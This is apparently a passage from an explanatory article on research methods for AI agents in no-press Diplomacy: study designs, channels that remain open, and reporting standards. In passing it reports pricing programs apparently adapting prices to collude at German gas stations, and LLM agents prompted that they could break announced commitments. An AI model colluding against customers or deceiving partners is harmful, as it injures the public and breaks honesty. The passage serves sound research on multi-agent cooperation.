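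A more basic objection is that a game may have little to do with a market. Anthony and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone could reduce real-world situations to something as abstract as Diplomacy. Their methods assume that everyone knows the rules and sees the whole position between turns, but a company may know a competitor's prices without knowing the competitor's costs or private discounts. A Diplomacy player who faces an alliance can also fight back or look for allies, while a customer who faces high prices can often do little except buy less.

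So silent Diplomacy can show that cooperation is possible without messages, but not how common it would be among companies. To estimate that, researchers need models of the specific market, like the pricing simulations, and then evidence from real markets. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments. Even field evidence can be overinterpreted. Hammond and colleagues say the German gas station results "strongly suggest" that the programs adapted their prices to collude, but the researchers who reported those results never saw how the programs worked.

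### Three ways to design a study

Researchers can study agents without messages, with messages, or both ways:

| Design | Example | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence only | Gray and colleagues' tests of SearchBot | How well does the agent play when it can communicate only through moves? | Whether messages would change its play |
| Talk only | Cicero's league games; *Democratizing Diplomacy*'s main benchmark | How well does the whole agent do when players can negotiate? | How much of its success comes from talking |
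| The same agents with and without messages | *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* | How does a message channel change these agents' behavior? | Whether other agents or partners would respond in the same way |

A study without messages is enough to test whether an agent can coordinate through moves, and a study with messages is enough to compare finished negotiators. Only the third design, which is easy to get wrong, can measure the effect of a no-press rule.

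Researchers have to silence every agent, because silencing only some would measure the disadvantage of being left out. The instructions for silent and talking agents should also match as closely as possible. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, the agents that could send messages read that messages are "strategic communication tools to influence behavior" and that they could act differently from what they had announced. These instructions might make an agent more suspicious or give it the idea of breaking its word. Silent agents could get a similar reminder that a friendly move doesn't commit anyone to making another one.

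If the agents learn from experience, researchers must also decide whether to train them separately for each condition. An agent trained with messages may do badly without them because it has never needed to interpret moves. Turning off its messages shows researchers how much it depends on them. To learn how well agents could do if they never had messages, researchers would have to train a new agent without them.

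The average score in Diplomacy stays at 14.3% whatever the players do, so researchers have to look at the orders to see whether messages helped the players work together.

### What a no-press study should report

Five details would make silent studies easier to interpret and compare:

- Any channels that remain, such as impossible orders, shared random numbers or notes that other agents can read.
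- What the players know about one another's identity. In the Diplodocus tournament that Bakhtin and colleagues ran, people knew that one player was an agent but not which one. A player with a known name can bring a reputation into the game, and others may trust or avoid that player before anyone has moved.
- How often the same players meet, and whether they can remember earlier games. The experts who looked for SearchBot's weaknesses had 35 games to learn its habits, a chance that strangers in a single game don't get.
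- Who the partners are and how they were trained. Results with copies, separately trained agents and people should appear separately, because DORA did very well with its own copies and poorly with almost everyone else.
- A measure of cooperation other than the score. For Diplomacy, this could be how often an agent supports other powers, together with the share of those supports that matched the other player's order and the share that were needed.
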